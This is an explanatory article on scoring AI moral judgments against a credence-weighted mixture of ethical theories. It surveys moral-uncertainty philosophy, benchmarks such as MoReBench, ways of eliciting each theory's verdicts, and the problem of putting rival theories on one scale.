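# Scoring AI moral judgments against a weighted mixture of ethical theories

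## What it means to score a moral judge against a mixture of theories

Researchers test the moral judgments of AI systems much as they test arithmetic, by giving the system a set of cases and comparing its answers with an answer key. The key for ethics, unlike the one for arithmetic, has been in dispute among philosophers since antiquity, so an auditor who wants to call an AI's moral judgment mistaken or biased first has to say what the correct judgment would have been. One proposal is to build the key from several ethical theories, weighting each by the probability that it is correct. Below, "moral judge" means the AI system under audit, and "mixture standard" means the combined verdict of the weighted theories.

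Suppose someone asks an AI whether to kill one innocent person when nothing else will save five others, and the AI advises against it. The advice is wrong under a utilitarian answer key that counts deaths, because following it leads to four more deaths than ignoring it, but right under a deontological key with an absolute ban on killing the innocent. If the AI gives the same advice in a hundred such cases, it scores 0 on the utilitarian key and 100 on the deontological one.

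Whether a judge appears biased also depends on the answer key. An auditor using the utilitarian key sees a hundred errors in the same direction and may well diagnose omission bias, a tendency to prefer harm through inaction to equal or smaller harm through action. Researchers have reported this bias in both people and language models. But the same answers contain no errors under the deontological key, so an auditor using that key would have no reason to diagnose a bias.

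### Three families of theory

Utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that produces the most total welfare, with everyone's welfare counting equally. It is the best-known form of consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their outcomes. A utilitarian will approve of a lie that prevents more harm than it causes.

Deontologists judge acts by duties and prohibitions, which can bind even when breaking them would lead to a better outcome. A strict deontologist thinks lying is wrong in itself, whatever the lie prevents. Others think a prohibition can be broken when enough is at stake.

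A virtue ethicist starts from the character of the person acting and asks what honesty, courage or compassion would lead that person to do. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026), a study of how consistently language models apply an ethical stance, says that a virtue ethicist faced with a possible lie may try to balance truthfulness against the virtue of protecting others from harm. A virtue-ethical answer key is harder to write because of this balancing. In the case of the one and the five, whoever writes the key has to decide which virtues are relevant and how to balance them, and two virtue ethicists could give different answers.

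### Moral uncertainty and the combined verdict

The idea of weighting theories comes from work on moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what morality requires rather than about the facts. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord give the example of Alice, who can spend £20 on a meal at a pleasant restaurant or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Alice knows these facts but doesn't know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, and learning more about bed nets wouldn't settle that.

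Her credence in a theory is her degree of belief that it is correct, a number between 0 and 1, and her credences across all the theories she considers sum to 1. The choiceworthiness of an option, on a given theory, is the strength of the reasons that theory provides for choosing it. Some theories only rank the options, while others also support judgments about how much better one option is than another, so numbers can represent choiceworthiness on those theories.

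Other authors use "moral uncertainty" without referring to credences in ethical theories. In *Dropouts in Confidence* (2025), it means the spread in a language model's own answers to a dilemma. *MORU* (Moral Reasoning under Uncertainty), a set of test questions in Inspect Evals, includes many about how to treat organisms that may be sentient.

Given credences and choiceworthiness, an auditor can combine the theories into one verdict on each case. The most discussed method is to multiply each option's choiceworthiness under each theory by the credence in that theory, add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest total.

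The option that scores highest under a mixture of theories need not be the best option under any single theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* retells a case by the philosopher Frank Jackson that shows why. Jill, a physician, can give her patient a drug that will very probably relieve a skin complaint but not completely cure it. She also has two other drugs, one that would cure the complaint completely and one that would kill the patient, but she can't tell which is which. She should prescribe the first drug, even though she knows that one of the others would be better.

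Jill is unsure of facts, but uncertainty about theories can work the same way. If utilitarianism and deontology rank different options first but the same option a close second, that second option can score highest under the mixture. A moral judge that recommends it would then be wrong on both single-theory keys but right on the mixture standard, so a mixture score is not an average of the scores on the separate keys.

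The choice between killing one person and letting five die offers no such compromise. For an auditor who splits credence evenly between utilitarianism and an absolute ban on killing, the verdict depends on whether four extra deaths are worse according to utilitarianism than breaking the ban is according to deontology. Credences alone cannot settle that. The comparison requires a common scale for the two theories, and it is not obvious that one exists.

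### Guiding, building and auditing

Philosophers developed these methods to guide people who have to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts how seventeenth-century Catholic theologians argued over how to act under moral uncertainty. The Jansenists held that one must avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong, while more permissive Jesuits allowed an act if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the principle forbidding it. Sustained modern discussion began with Ted Lockhart's book *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000). In all this work, the credences belong to the person choosing, who has to act before the ethical questions are settled.

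MacAskill and colleagues express the combined verdict in terms of how "appropriate" each option is. One option is more appropriate than another if a rational and morally conscientious person with the same options and beliefs would prefer it. An option can be inappropriate because every theory the person takes seriously condemns it, and still be the right act according to the true theory.

Computer scientists have since used this framework to build systems that act on a mixture of theories. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), each theory assigns a choiceworthiness to every action in every situation, and a program learns a policy that compromises between the theories. The credences are fixed and represent the beliefs of the program or its designer. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) instead treats credence as the extent to which a given society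 advocates a theory, which sounds closer to a measure of support than to a probability of being correct. *Accounting for Context* (2026) lets a robot's credences shift with its circumstances. Because the credences must still sum to 1, lowering the credence in one theory may mean raising it in another that the circumstances did not affect.

One of these building projects, *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023), resembles an audit. It combined the outputs of models based on three ethical theories by the multiply-and-add method and compared the result with commonsense morality. The mixture agreed with common sense better than a single model did, and about as well as Delphi, an existing system for moral judgment. The test was small. The part that used PhD students as raters had at most 16 pairs of sentences and no dilemmas. More importantly, the project used common sense as the standard for testing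 the mixture, whereas an audit against a mixture uses the mixture itself as the standard.

Auditing also differs from guiding a choice. Alice applies her own credences to her own decision, while an auditor applies somebody's credences to the answers of a system that may hold different ones, or none. Calling an answer "mistaken" then means only that a conscientious person with those credences would have preferred another answer. That is a weaker charge than "morally wrong", and some philosophers doubt that a mixture has even that much authority. Alice also has to do something with the £20, whereas an auditor who finds the theories almost evenly split can drop the case from the test or record it as contested. The need to act, which is a large part of the argument for combining theories, therefore applies only partly to auditing.

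### How far anyone has audited an AI this way

As of December 2026, no published audit seems to state its credences in ethical theories and score an AI against the combined verdict, although a search can easily miss one. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar's *Beyond Verdicts* surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Of these, 52 compare the models' judgments with a reference standard. The standards it describes range from crowd workers' annotations to experts' opinions, and none is a credence-weighted mixture. Snoswell and colleagues would prefer researchers to give up on a single correct answer outside extreme cases and ask instead whether a model's verdicts are reasonable and consistent. Both approaches respond to moral disagreement, but a mixture standard keeps the answer key and represents the disagreement in it as weights on the competing theories.

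Most work that uses ethical theories takes them one at a time. *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning built on 1,000 scenarios, has a companion set that examines how models reason under each of five ethical frameworks. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) classifies the reasoning that models produce on trolley dilemmas, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. Philosophy Bench, which Benedict Brady released in spring 2026, does something similar with 100 everyday scenarios. According to The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals*, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 complied with only 24 percent of the requests that would have broken a deontological principle, and xAI's Grok 4.2 was the most consequentialist of the leading models. Results like these show where a model falls between two theories, but not whether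 it should fall somewhere else.

*Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) is structured much like a mixture audit. It compares the compromises that people and language models propose with the results of two aggregation rules, one utilitarian and one contractualist. However, the rules combine people's preferences rather than the verdicts of theories.

*Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) comes closest to using a mixture score. It rates answers from people and three language models on 14 criteria, each from 0 to 100. Five criteria belong to deontology, four to utilitarianism and five to virtue ethics. The overall score is the simple mean of all 14, so deontology and virtue ethics each have a weight of about 0.36 and utilitarianism has about 0.29. These weights come from the number of criteria per theory, not from anyone's credence in the theories. The last column of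 the table shows the overall score recalculated for an auditor with a credence of 0.8 in deontology and 0.1 in each of the other two.

| Answers from | Deontology | Utilitarianism | Virtue ethics | Published overall score | Score with credences 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76.88 | 73.75 | 72.69 | 74.49 | 76.1 |
| GPT-5 | 92.56 | 85.00 | 89.13 | 89.17 | 91.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.50 | 77.11 | 81.38 | 83.06 | 87.4 |
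| Qwen 3.5 122B | 88.50 | 80.86 | 83.19 | 84.42 | 87.2 |

GPT-5 leads on every theory, so it ranks first under any choice of credences. Claude and Qwen swap places, though by a very small margin. The recalculation also treats a point on the deontological criteria as worth the same as a point on the utilitarian ones, which raises the common-scale problem again.

### The auditor's decisions

A full audit against a mixture standard takes six decisions, and the later ones depend on the earlier.

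1. Choose the theories, and a version of each, because a ban on killing that never gives way and one that yields to save a million lives are both deontological and will sometimes disagree.
2. Put the theories on one scale, so that extra deaths on utilitarianism can count against a broken prohibition on deontology.
3. Pick an aggregation rule, the procedure that turns the theories' verdicts and credences into one verdict, which might be the multiply-and-add method or a moral parliament, an idea from Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord in which delegates for the theories bargain and vote.
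4. Set the weights and say whose credences they are, a matter on which MacAskill and colleagues offer little help, since they argue that people should be reasonably unsure of their moral views but not how credence should fall across the theories.
5. Measure what the moral judge actually thinks about each case, which takes more than asking once: Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, shifted some models' moral judgments by 30% or more by adding an irrelevant anecdote or picture to the question.
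6. Score the answers, which includes deciding whether a miss on a near-tie should cost as much as a miss on a case where all the theories agree.

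## Choosing the theories and getting each one's verdict on each case

An auditor first has to decide which ethical theories to include and how finely to divide them. There is no single utilitarian answer to look up for a dilemma, for example, because some utilitarians care about happiness and others about satisfied preferences, and some count animals while others count only people. The auditor then needs a verdict from each theory on each case.

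### How finely to divide a theory

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, describe someone with 90% credence in utilitarianism and 10% in ethical egoism, the view that people ought to do whatever best serves their own interests. This person finds ten variants of utilitarianism equally plausible, so each variant gets 9%. Egoism then has more credence than any single variant, even though the variants together have nine times as much as egoism.

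Suppose this person finds a wallet full of cash. All ten utilitarian variants favour returning it, and egoism favours keeping it. My Favourite Theory, a rule that follows only the theory with the highest credence, recommends keeping the wallet, even though the finder is 90% sure that this is wrong. If we count the ten variants as one theory, the same rule recommends returning it, although the finder's moral beliefs haven't changed.

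Rules that add up credence across theories avoid this problem. My Favourite Option picks the option most likely to be permissible. That is returning the wallet, at 90%, no matter how many utilitarian variants share the credence. Splitting utilitarianism into variants doesn't change the multiply-and-add result either. Suppose the theories share a common scale, and returning the wallet scores 10 units higher than keeping it on every utilitarian variant and 10 units lower on egoism. With a single version of utilitarianism, returning the wallet leads by 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 units. With ten variants at 9% each, it leads by 10 × (0.09 × 10) − 0.1 × 10, which is also 8.

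This stability depends on dividing a theory's credence among its variants. If the auditor instead gives every theory on the list equal weight, utilitarianism has half the weight when it appears once beside egoism, and 91% when it appears as ten variants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out a separate weakness of My Favourite Option, which is that its result can depend on how finely one divides the options. In an audit, the result can therefore depend on how the auditor words the choices.

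Dividing theories too coarsely causes a different problem. In another of Newberry and Ord's examples, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% credence in a utilitarianism that counts only human welfare, 30% in one that also counts pigs but not clams, 10% in one that counts all animals, and 20% in a deontological ban on eating pork. Utilitarianism has 80% of her credence, but its three versions permit three different dishes, so an auditor who treated it as one theory would have no single verdict to record.

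The philosophers Gustafsson and Torpman, who once defended My Favourite Theory, treat two views as the same theory only if they could never disagree about what to do. As the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, this can leave the "favourite" with less than 1% of someone's credence. An auditor can use a looser test and split a theory only if its versions disagree about a case in the audit.

### What the menu leaves out

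*Accounting for Context* defines an ethical framework as a set of theories, each with a credence strictly between 0 and 1, and then uses just two, deontology and utilitarianism. Every theory in the set therefore has some influence, and leaving a theory out has the same effect as giving it a credence of 0. So choosing the theories is already a coarse way of setting weights.

Other researchers use five theories. *MoReBench* uses Kantian deontology, Benthamite utilitarianism, Aristotelian virtue ethics and two theories based on agreement. Under Scanlon's contractualism, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Under Gauthier's contractarianism, the right rules are the ones that rational, self-interested bargainers would accept. *OMIT the Action* (2026), a study of omission bias in language models, replaces Gauthier's theory with Nel Noddings' care ethics,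 which puts responsibilities within relationships first. In one of its examples, deontology and virtue ethics give the same verdict and care ethics gives the opposite one, so leaving out care ethics would hide that disagreement.

*Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) adopts the five theories used in MoReBench and gives three criteria for choosing a set of theories. The set should span the major traditions of normative ethics, capture different kinds of moral evaluation, and include only theories that researchers have already validated for use with language models. The last criterion is convenient, but it favours the theories that earlier researchers happened to test, which were mostly Western academic ones.

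*Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists some ethical ideas missing from the usual trio of consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. These include Confucian *ren*, which it connects with obligations that depend on one's role, and Daoist *wu-wei*, which favours minimal and reversible interventions. It also mentions the Persian traditions of *akhlaq* and *adab*, and the *maqasid*, the aims of Islamic law.

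Including these traditions can change the verdict on a case. In the *Analects*, Confucius hears of a man who testified that his own father had stolen a sheep, and replies that among his people a son would cover for his father. A utilitarian gives the father's interests no extra weight, and none of MoReBench's five theories starts from the duties of a son. Care ethics might support Confucius's answer, so a set of theories that includes it would leave out less.

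Who applies the theories also matters. Of the 53 experts who wrote MoReBench's grading criteria, 83% came from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, and four came from India, Korea or Mexico. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) similarly criticizes datasets of ethical reasoning because their Western-leaning annotators may obscure real differences in values.

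*Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* warns that communities interpret dignity, justice and public benefit differently, so an auditor who adds Confucian or Islamic ethics would need to divide it into versions, as with utilitarianism. The auditor would also need someone competent to work out each version's verdicts. If that isn't possible, the auditor should at least limit the claim to "mistaken according to a mixture of these five theories".

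### Asking experts

The most direct way to find out what a theory recommends is to ask people who know it well. For the main part of MoReBench, experts wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 scenarios, with at least 20 criteria for each scenario. They weighted each criterion from −3 for a critical flaw to +3 for something essential, and a second expert reviewed every list.

In one scenario, the leader of a Himalayan expedition must decide whether to push on to the summit for medical research, although the strongest climber shows early signs of altitude sickness. A response gains points for weighing the research against the climber's well-being and for reaching a clear conclusion. It loses points for recommending that the team leave the sick climber behind with a colleague. The score does not depend on whether the response recommends going on or turning back.

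That neutrality is deliberate. To check it, experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases. The two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, a difference that chance could easily explain. The main part of MoReBench is therefore a fair test of reasoning, but it contains no verdicts that an auditor could put in an answer key.

A separate part comes closer, with 150 scenarios, 30 for each of the five theories. The experts wrote their criteria for each scenario using only the assigned theory. The researchers then told 14 models to reason within that theory and used another language model to grade both their final answers and their thinking traces, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before answering.

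| Theory | Final answers, average | Final answers, lowest and highest model | Thinking traces, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kantian deontology | 77.4 | 70.4 to 81.3 | 65.9 |
| Benthamite utilitarianism | 76.0 | 66.4 to 81.8 | 64.8 |
| Aristotelian virtue ethics | 73.5 | 63.6 to 78.5 | 58.0 |
| Scanlonian contractualism | 73.1 | 62.9 to 79.4 | 62.6 |
| Gauthierian contractarianism | 68.8 | 55.0 to 78.3 | 56.7 |

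The final answers are more useful to an auditor than the traces, partly because companies with closed models tend to release only summaries of the traces. The models date from 2025 and newer ones have surpassed them, so the order of the theories is more informative than the absolute scores. Models did best on Kant and Bentham. MoReBench suggests this may be because those theories are prominent in academic writing or because of how companies train models. But each theory had its own scenarios and criteria, so Gauthier's may have been harder.

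Even this part grades reasoning rather than verdicts, so it can't serve as an answer key for a mixture, which needs every theory's verdict on the same case. An auditor could extend the method, but 1,000 cases and five theories would require 5,000 expert verdicts, or 10,000 if a second expert works through each case independently. The definitions would also need to be more precise. MoReBench's utilitarian experts could take well-being to mean happiness, satisfied preferences or met needs, which can lead to different verdicts when someone wants something that will make them miserable.

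### How complete are the experts' lists?

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) had language models write criteria for MoReBench's scenarios, as its experts had done. On a sample of 100 cases, the lists from three leading models covered 84 to 89% of the experts' criteria.

The models also listed many considerations that the experts did not. Zhu and Lazar picked the 100 cases where the experts seemed to have the most material that the models lacked, and compared the experts' lists with those of eleven models. They counted 5,748 considerations that only a model listed and 2,542 that only the experts listed, a ratio of 2.26.

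Much of this surplus has little to do with right and wrong. The largest group, with 2,559 items from the models and 542 from the experts, concerns practical wisdom and framing, such as presenting both sides fairly or suggesting workable steps. Another group, with 829 items from the models and 285 from the experts, concerns humility about what one knows. Without these two groups, the ratio falls to about 1.4. The experts had slightly more items on consequences, 917 to the models' 878. The models had 397 items on duties, rights and autonomy that the experts lacked, and the experts had 237 that the models lacked. This difference is more worrying for someone building a key than missed advice about tone, because an overlooked duty can reverse a deontological verdict.

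Zhu and Lazar also had GPT-5.4 check the experts' criteria against MoReBench's own rule that a criterion should fit most good answers, and had a second model review the changes. The two models rewrote 44% of the criteria, and the average score of the tested models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Loosening any test raises scores, which accounts for some of that rise. After the rewrite, the very small Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2, which suggests that the new criteria are too easy to separate weak models from strong ones. Still, if rewording can move the average by 18 points, expert authorship alone doesn't make the criteria reliable. Zhu and Lazar studied the theory-neutral criteria, but the experts on the theory part worked from much the same instructions and may have made the same mistakes.

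### Training a model on a theory

Because expert verdicts are expensive, some researchers train a model on examples labelled by theory and let it judge new cases, sometimes as one component of a mixture. *MoralReason* (2025) added utilitarian, deontological and virtue-ethical reasoning to 680 ambiguous scenarios. It then trained models with rewards for matching both a theory's decision and its way of reasoning. On unfamiliar scenarios, the models' alignment score rose by 0.757 for utilitarianism but only 0.450 for deontology.

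Results differ on which theory is hardest for models. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) tested models on ETHICS, a 2020 dataset that sorts its items by moral framework, and found the utilitarian items hardest. But in MoReBench, utilitarian reasoning was among the models' strengths. The two tests require different things, so an auditor can't assume that a model that did well on one will produce sound utilitarian verdicts elsewhere.

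It is also unclear what such a model learns. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained separate copies of a small model, Mistral 7B, on replies revised to fit consequentialist, Kantian or neo-Aristotelian principles. The training set for each copy had 1,000 examples, half ordinary helpful answers and half replies to harmful requests. The researchers then asked the copies whether they would endorse statements typical of each theory. The consequentialist copy became more utilitarian and less deontological, and the Kantian copy moved the opposite way. The neo-Aristotelian result is harder to interpret because the model leaned towards virtue ethics before this training.

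These shifts are surprising given the training data, because all reasonable theories recommend much the same response to a request for help with harassment or theft. Del Pinal and colleagues think the training brings out a character the model had already learned in pretraining. If they are right, the model's verdict on a hard case may reflect how the pretraining text portrays utilitarians, which could be a caricature. Agreeing with a statement about moral rules is also much easier than applying the rules correctly to a case.

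### Telling a model which theory to use

The easiest method is to instruct an ordinary model to reason as a utilitarian or a Kantian would. *OMIT the Action* does this with five philosophical personas. It uses their disagreements to find difficult cases and explicitly does not treat their answers as the truth.

*Where Paths Split* (2026) includes a prompt for having a model judge someone's behaviour from the perspective of a specific framework. The prompt also gives percentage weights for deontology and utilitarianism, with an instruction to settle close cases in favour of the theory with more weight. This puts almost a whole mixture standard into one prompt, but the auditor sees only the final verdict and can't check what either theory contributed.

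*Incoherent by Design?*, the consistency study from August 2026, tested three small open models on four scenarios. It used three wordings for each theory, which suggested the theory without naming it, and collected 108 answers. The researchers translated the answers into logical statements, partly with AI help, and looked for contradictions between pairs of answers from the same model about the same scenario and theory. Going by the results for each scenario, 9 of 36 pairs conflicted for deontology, 7 of 36 for utilitarianism and 3 of 36 for virtue ethics. The study's headline figure of 78% comes from a single scenario, about lying to a dying mother with dementia who keeps asking for her dead husband, in which 7 of 9 deontology pairs conflicted.

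The prompts probably caused some of these conflicts. One wording presents the lie as a violation of the duty to tell the truth, while another presents telling the truth as a failure to protect a vulnerable person. Deontologists could disagree about that case too. Some of the conflicts are also minor. In one pair that the study counts as conflicting, the first answer says whether the lie is right depends on motives and consequences, and the second says it depends on weighing honesty against harm. These are close to the same view.

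The answers quoted in the study suggest a simpler problem, that the model didn't stay within the theory. When the prompt about the mother appealed to duty, Llama 3.1 8B still made the answer depend partly on consequences, which a strict deontologist would reject. When a prompt about library funding appealed to total benefit, the same model defended small branches on grounds of equality and social justice. An auditor who recorded these answers as the verdicts of deontology and utilitarianism would be recording Llama's own moral judgments. Larger models would probably do better, especially if the prompt named and defined the theory, but results from three small models can't show by how much.

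### What a wrong verdict does to the key

An unreliable verdict from one theory can make the answer key wrong. In the case of the lie to the mother, suppose an auditor has a credence of 0.45 in utilitarianism, which favours the lie, 0.15 in a version of virtue ethics that favours the truth, and 0.40 in deontology. If the model playing the deontologist condemns the lie, the truth wins by 0.55 to 0.45 when the credences are added up. If a different wording leads that model to approve of the lie, the lie wins by 0.85 to 0.15. The credences and the aggregation rule are the same in both cases, so choosing them more carefully would not have revealed the mistake.

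Using more theories creates more chances of getting a verdict wrong. If each verdict has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, 27% of cases will contain at least one wrong verdict with three theories, and 41% with five. Most of these errors won't change the combined verdict, because the other theories will outweigh them. They are most likely to change it when the theories are closely balanced, and those are often the cases an auditor wanted a mixture for.

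Errors are harder to notice when every theory's verdicts share them. Suppose an auditor is testing a moral judge for omission bias and uses a similar model to supply all the theories' verdicts. If that model also leans towards inaction, it will bias those verdicts and the answer key built from them, and the moral judge will appear unbiased.

An auditor can catch some of this by asking for each verdict in several neutral wordings and having a specialist in each theory check a sample. If the answers still conflict, leaving the entry blank is safer than picking one. Virtue ethics may end up with many blanks, and the auditor then has to decide whether to shift its credence to the other theories in those cases or drop the cases from the test.

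## Putting rival theories on one scale

To combine the theories' verdicts on a case, an auditor has to compare how much is at stake according to each theory. For example, an auditor might split credence evenly between deontology and utilitarianism when judging a choice between killing one person and letting five die. The auditor then has to know whether breaking the ban on killing is worse according to deontology than four extra deaths are according to utilitarianism. Philosophers call this kind of comparison an intertheoretic comparison.

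Let the exchange rate x be the number of deaths that would be as bad, on utilitarianism, as breaking the ban is on deontology. Utilitarianism then contributes 0.5 × 4 = 2 units in favour of killing, and deontology contributes 0.5 × x units in favour of refraining. Killing wins if x is below 4 and refraining wins if x is above 4, so the same answer from an AI can be right or wrong depending on x. With a credence of only 0.1 in deontology, refraining still wins for any x above 36. If no number of deaths could be as bad as breaking the ban, refraining wins given any credence in deontology above zero, which is an instance of fanaticism.

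### What a theory's numbers mean

The usual way to assign numbers to a theory's options is to compare them with gambles. Suppose that, on some theory, option A is better than B and B is better than C. If B is as good as a coin toss between A and C, then B lies halfway between them in value. Enough comparisons of this kind put all the theory's options on a scale.

That scale has no natural zero or unit, like the Celsius scale. If the function CW gives a theory's choiceworthiness scores, then k × CW + c represents the theory equally well, for any positive k and any c. The choice of c never affects which option wins under the multiply-and-add method, because it shifts every option's score by the same amount. But the choice of k can change the winner. For example, multiplying all of deontology's scores by 100 gives it 100 times as much weight in the mixture, without changing any of its verdicts.

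We can convert Celsius into Fahrenheit because both measure temperature. Philosophers disagree about whether rival moral theories also measure a common quantity, and about what to do if they don't.

### The case against comparison

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Edward Gracely and Brian Hedden think this problem has no solution. Gracely concludes that people should follow the theory they find most probable, and Hedden concludes that their moral uncertainty makes no difference to what they ought to do. An auditor who accepted either view would go back to a key based on one theory.

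MacAskill and colleagues discuss three arguments for this scepticism. The most general starts from the free choice of k. If a moral theory is only a ranking of options and gambles, no fact about the theory fixes its unit, so it makes no sense to ask how many units of utilitarianism equal one unit of deontology.

Another argument is that even similar theories can be hard to compare. Prioritarianism resembles utilitarianism but gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. This could mean that benefits to the badly off count for more than they do under utilitarianism, or that benefits to the well off count for less. Both interpretations produce the same ranking of options.

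Hedden adds that natural-looking comparisons between theories can have absurd results. Suppose a policy would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion but halve average happiness. Total happiness would double, so a utilitarian who cares about the total favours the policy, while one who cares about the average opposes it. If a unit of total happiness counts the same as a unit of average happiness, the policy scores higher unless credence in the total view is below about one in 12 billion. A different exchange rate only changes the population size at which one theory dominates.

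MacAskill and colleagues answer that hard cases show only that some comparisons fail. Other comparisons seem easy. If animals have the same rights as humans, killing them is a far more serious wrong than if they don't, and people understand that statement even though it compares two moral views. MacAskill and colleagues also deny that extreme stakes count against a comparison. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. The stakes of that possibility were far greater than anything else in the decision, but this was no reason to think that destroying the planet would matter less.

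These replies don't answer the argument about units, which would also rule out the easy comparisons. To answer it, a defender of comparison has to find something in a moral theory, besides its ranking, that fixes the unit.

### Shared values as common ground

One possible way to put two theories on the same scale is to use a value they share. Suppose one version of utilitarianism counts only humans and another also counts animals. It is natural to assume that saving a human life matters equally in both, and that assumption determines how to convert units of value in one theory into units in the other.

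Andrew Sepielli, developing a suggestion by Jacob Ross, tried to make this idea precise. He proposed that if two theories agree on the ratio of the gap between options A and B to the gap between options B and C, then each gap has the same size on both theories.

MacAskill and colleagues show that this proposal leads to contradictions. In their example, Annie and Betty are both 16, and a drug would give each of them nine more years. Utilitarianism and prioritarianism agree that saving both is twice as good as saving one, so the proposal applies. If the prioritarian values a life at the square root of its length, saving Annie is worth √25 − √16 = 1 on prioritarianism and 9 on utilitarianism, so one prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian units. But if both women are 64, saving Annie is worth √73 − √64, or about 0.54, on prioritarianism and still 9 on utilitarianism, so one prioritarian unit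 equals about 17 utilitarian units instead of 9. Sepielli later gave up the proposal.

Christian Tarsney instead compares theories through the kinds of reasons they share. If two theories both value beauty, the reasons to promote beauty are equally strong on both, unless something explains a difference. This can go wrong when someone has credence in several overlapping theories. Suppose a unit of pleasure equals a unit of knowledge on one theory, a unit of knowledge equals a unit of beauty on another, and a unit of beauty equals two units of pleasure on a third. If each value is worth the same on every theory, then a unit of pleasure is worth two units of pleasure. Tarsney replies that anyone with these credences needs a further belief to explain why some value is worth more on one theory than on another. MacAskill and colleagues think this reply assumes what a sceptic denies, that values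 can be compared across theories.

The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that shared values offer little help in comparing utilitarianism with Kantian ethics. They help more when the deontological theory also counts deaths. Suppose a deontological theory permits killing one person only to save at least 100. Breaking the constraint is then about as bad as 99 deaths, on top of the victim's own. If killing one person would save only five, it would save a net four lives, so deontology favors refraining by 99 − 4 = 95 deaths' worth, while utilitarianism favors killing by 4. If a death matters equally on both theories, refraining scores higher unless credence in utilitarianism exceeds 95/99, or about 96%. An absolute ban on killing has no threshold, so an exchange rate can't be calculated this way.

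### A universal scale

MacAskill and colleagues propose that all moral theories describe a single quantity, choiceworthiness, which they treat as a real property of options. On this view, rival theories are different claims about how much choiceworthiness each option has, just as two physical theories can give different values for the same object's mass. Jennifer Carr has suggested a similar idea.

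If they are right, two theories can rank all options identically and still differ in how much everything matters. Their example is Sophie, who at first believes that her family's welfare counts for more than strangers' welfare, then comes to believe that everyone's counts equally. She might decide either that her family matters less than she thought, or that strangers matter as much as she always thought her family did. Both changes lead her to the same ranking of options, but helping anyone matters more after the second.

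According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, it isn't obvious that all theories use the same scale, or that two theories with identical rankings are rivals. Even if they are rivals, it is unclear what evidence could favour one over the other.

That last doubt matters most for an audit. MacAskill and colleagues accept that every theory comes in infinitely many versions that differ only in scale, and they treat choosing an exchange rate as dividing credence among those versions. Suppose an auditor with 0.5 credence in deontology splits it evenly between a version on which breaking the ban is as bad as 2 deaths and one on which it is as bad as 20. Refraining scores 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 20 = 5.5 units and killing scores 0.5 × 4 = 2, so refraining scores higher. If we replace the 20 with 5, refraining scores only 1.75 and killing scores higher. Intuition can rule out absurd versions, such as one on which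 a white lie is as bad as a million deaths, but it is hard to see how it could settle whether 5 or 20 is correct.

### Giving each theory an equal say

An auditor who can't find a common scale can impose one by normalisation, which means rescaling each theory's scores so that some property of the scores is the same for every theory. The aim is for theories with equal credence to have equal influence, regardless of the arbitrary units in which each was scored.

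Ted Lockhart proposes giving every theory the same range of scores in each choice, so that each theory's best option gets, say, 1 and its worst gets 0. He compares this to an election, which counts votes equally however strongly the voters feel. Sepielli objects that theories, unlike voters, can't be treated unfairly, and that equalising the range is arbitrary, since one could just as well equalise the gap between the best option and the average one. The exchange rate between two theories also changes from one choice to the next. As the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, someone who follows the method can therefore make a series of choices that is worse than an available alternative according to every theory they take seriously.

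In cases with only two options, which are common in tests of moral judgment, the method gives every theory that isn't indifferent a gap of exactly 1 between the options, so the option with more credence behind it wins. With 0.51 credence in the ban and 0.49 in utilitarianism, refraining wins whether it leads to four more deaths or four million.

Equalising the range across all possible options, rather than within each choice, would let some choices have higher stakes than others. But many utilitarian theories have no best or worst possible outcome, so they have no range to equalise. Theories that do have a range can end up with too much influence. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone with 99% credence in a utilitarianism whose worst outcome is 10 billion people living in agony, and 1% credence in an absolutist theory on which all forbidden acts are about equally wrong. Equalising the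 range makes a lie under the absolutist theory as bad as that worst outcome under utilitarianism, so this person must not lie even to save their family from a murderer.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord propose equalising the variance instead. The variance is the average squared distance of a theory's scores from their mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. To normalise a score, the auditor subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. The absolutist theory puts nearly all options at one extreme or the other, which gives it a large variance for its range. Equalising the variance therefore shrinks its range relative to utilitarianism's.

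MacAskill and colleagues give two arguments that variance is the right measure of a theory's influence. First, a theory on which all options are equally good has no influence on a mixture. If we treat a theory's scores as the coordinates of a point, the distance from that point to the nearest theory of that kind is proportional to the standard deviation of its scores. Theories with equal variance are therefore equally far from having no influence.

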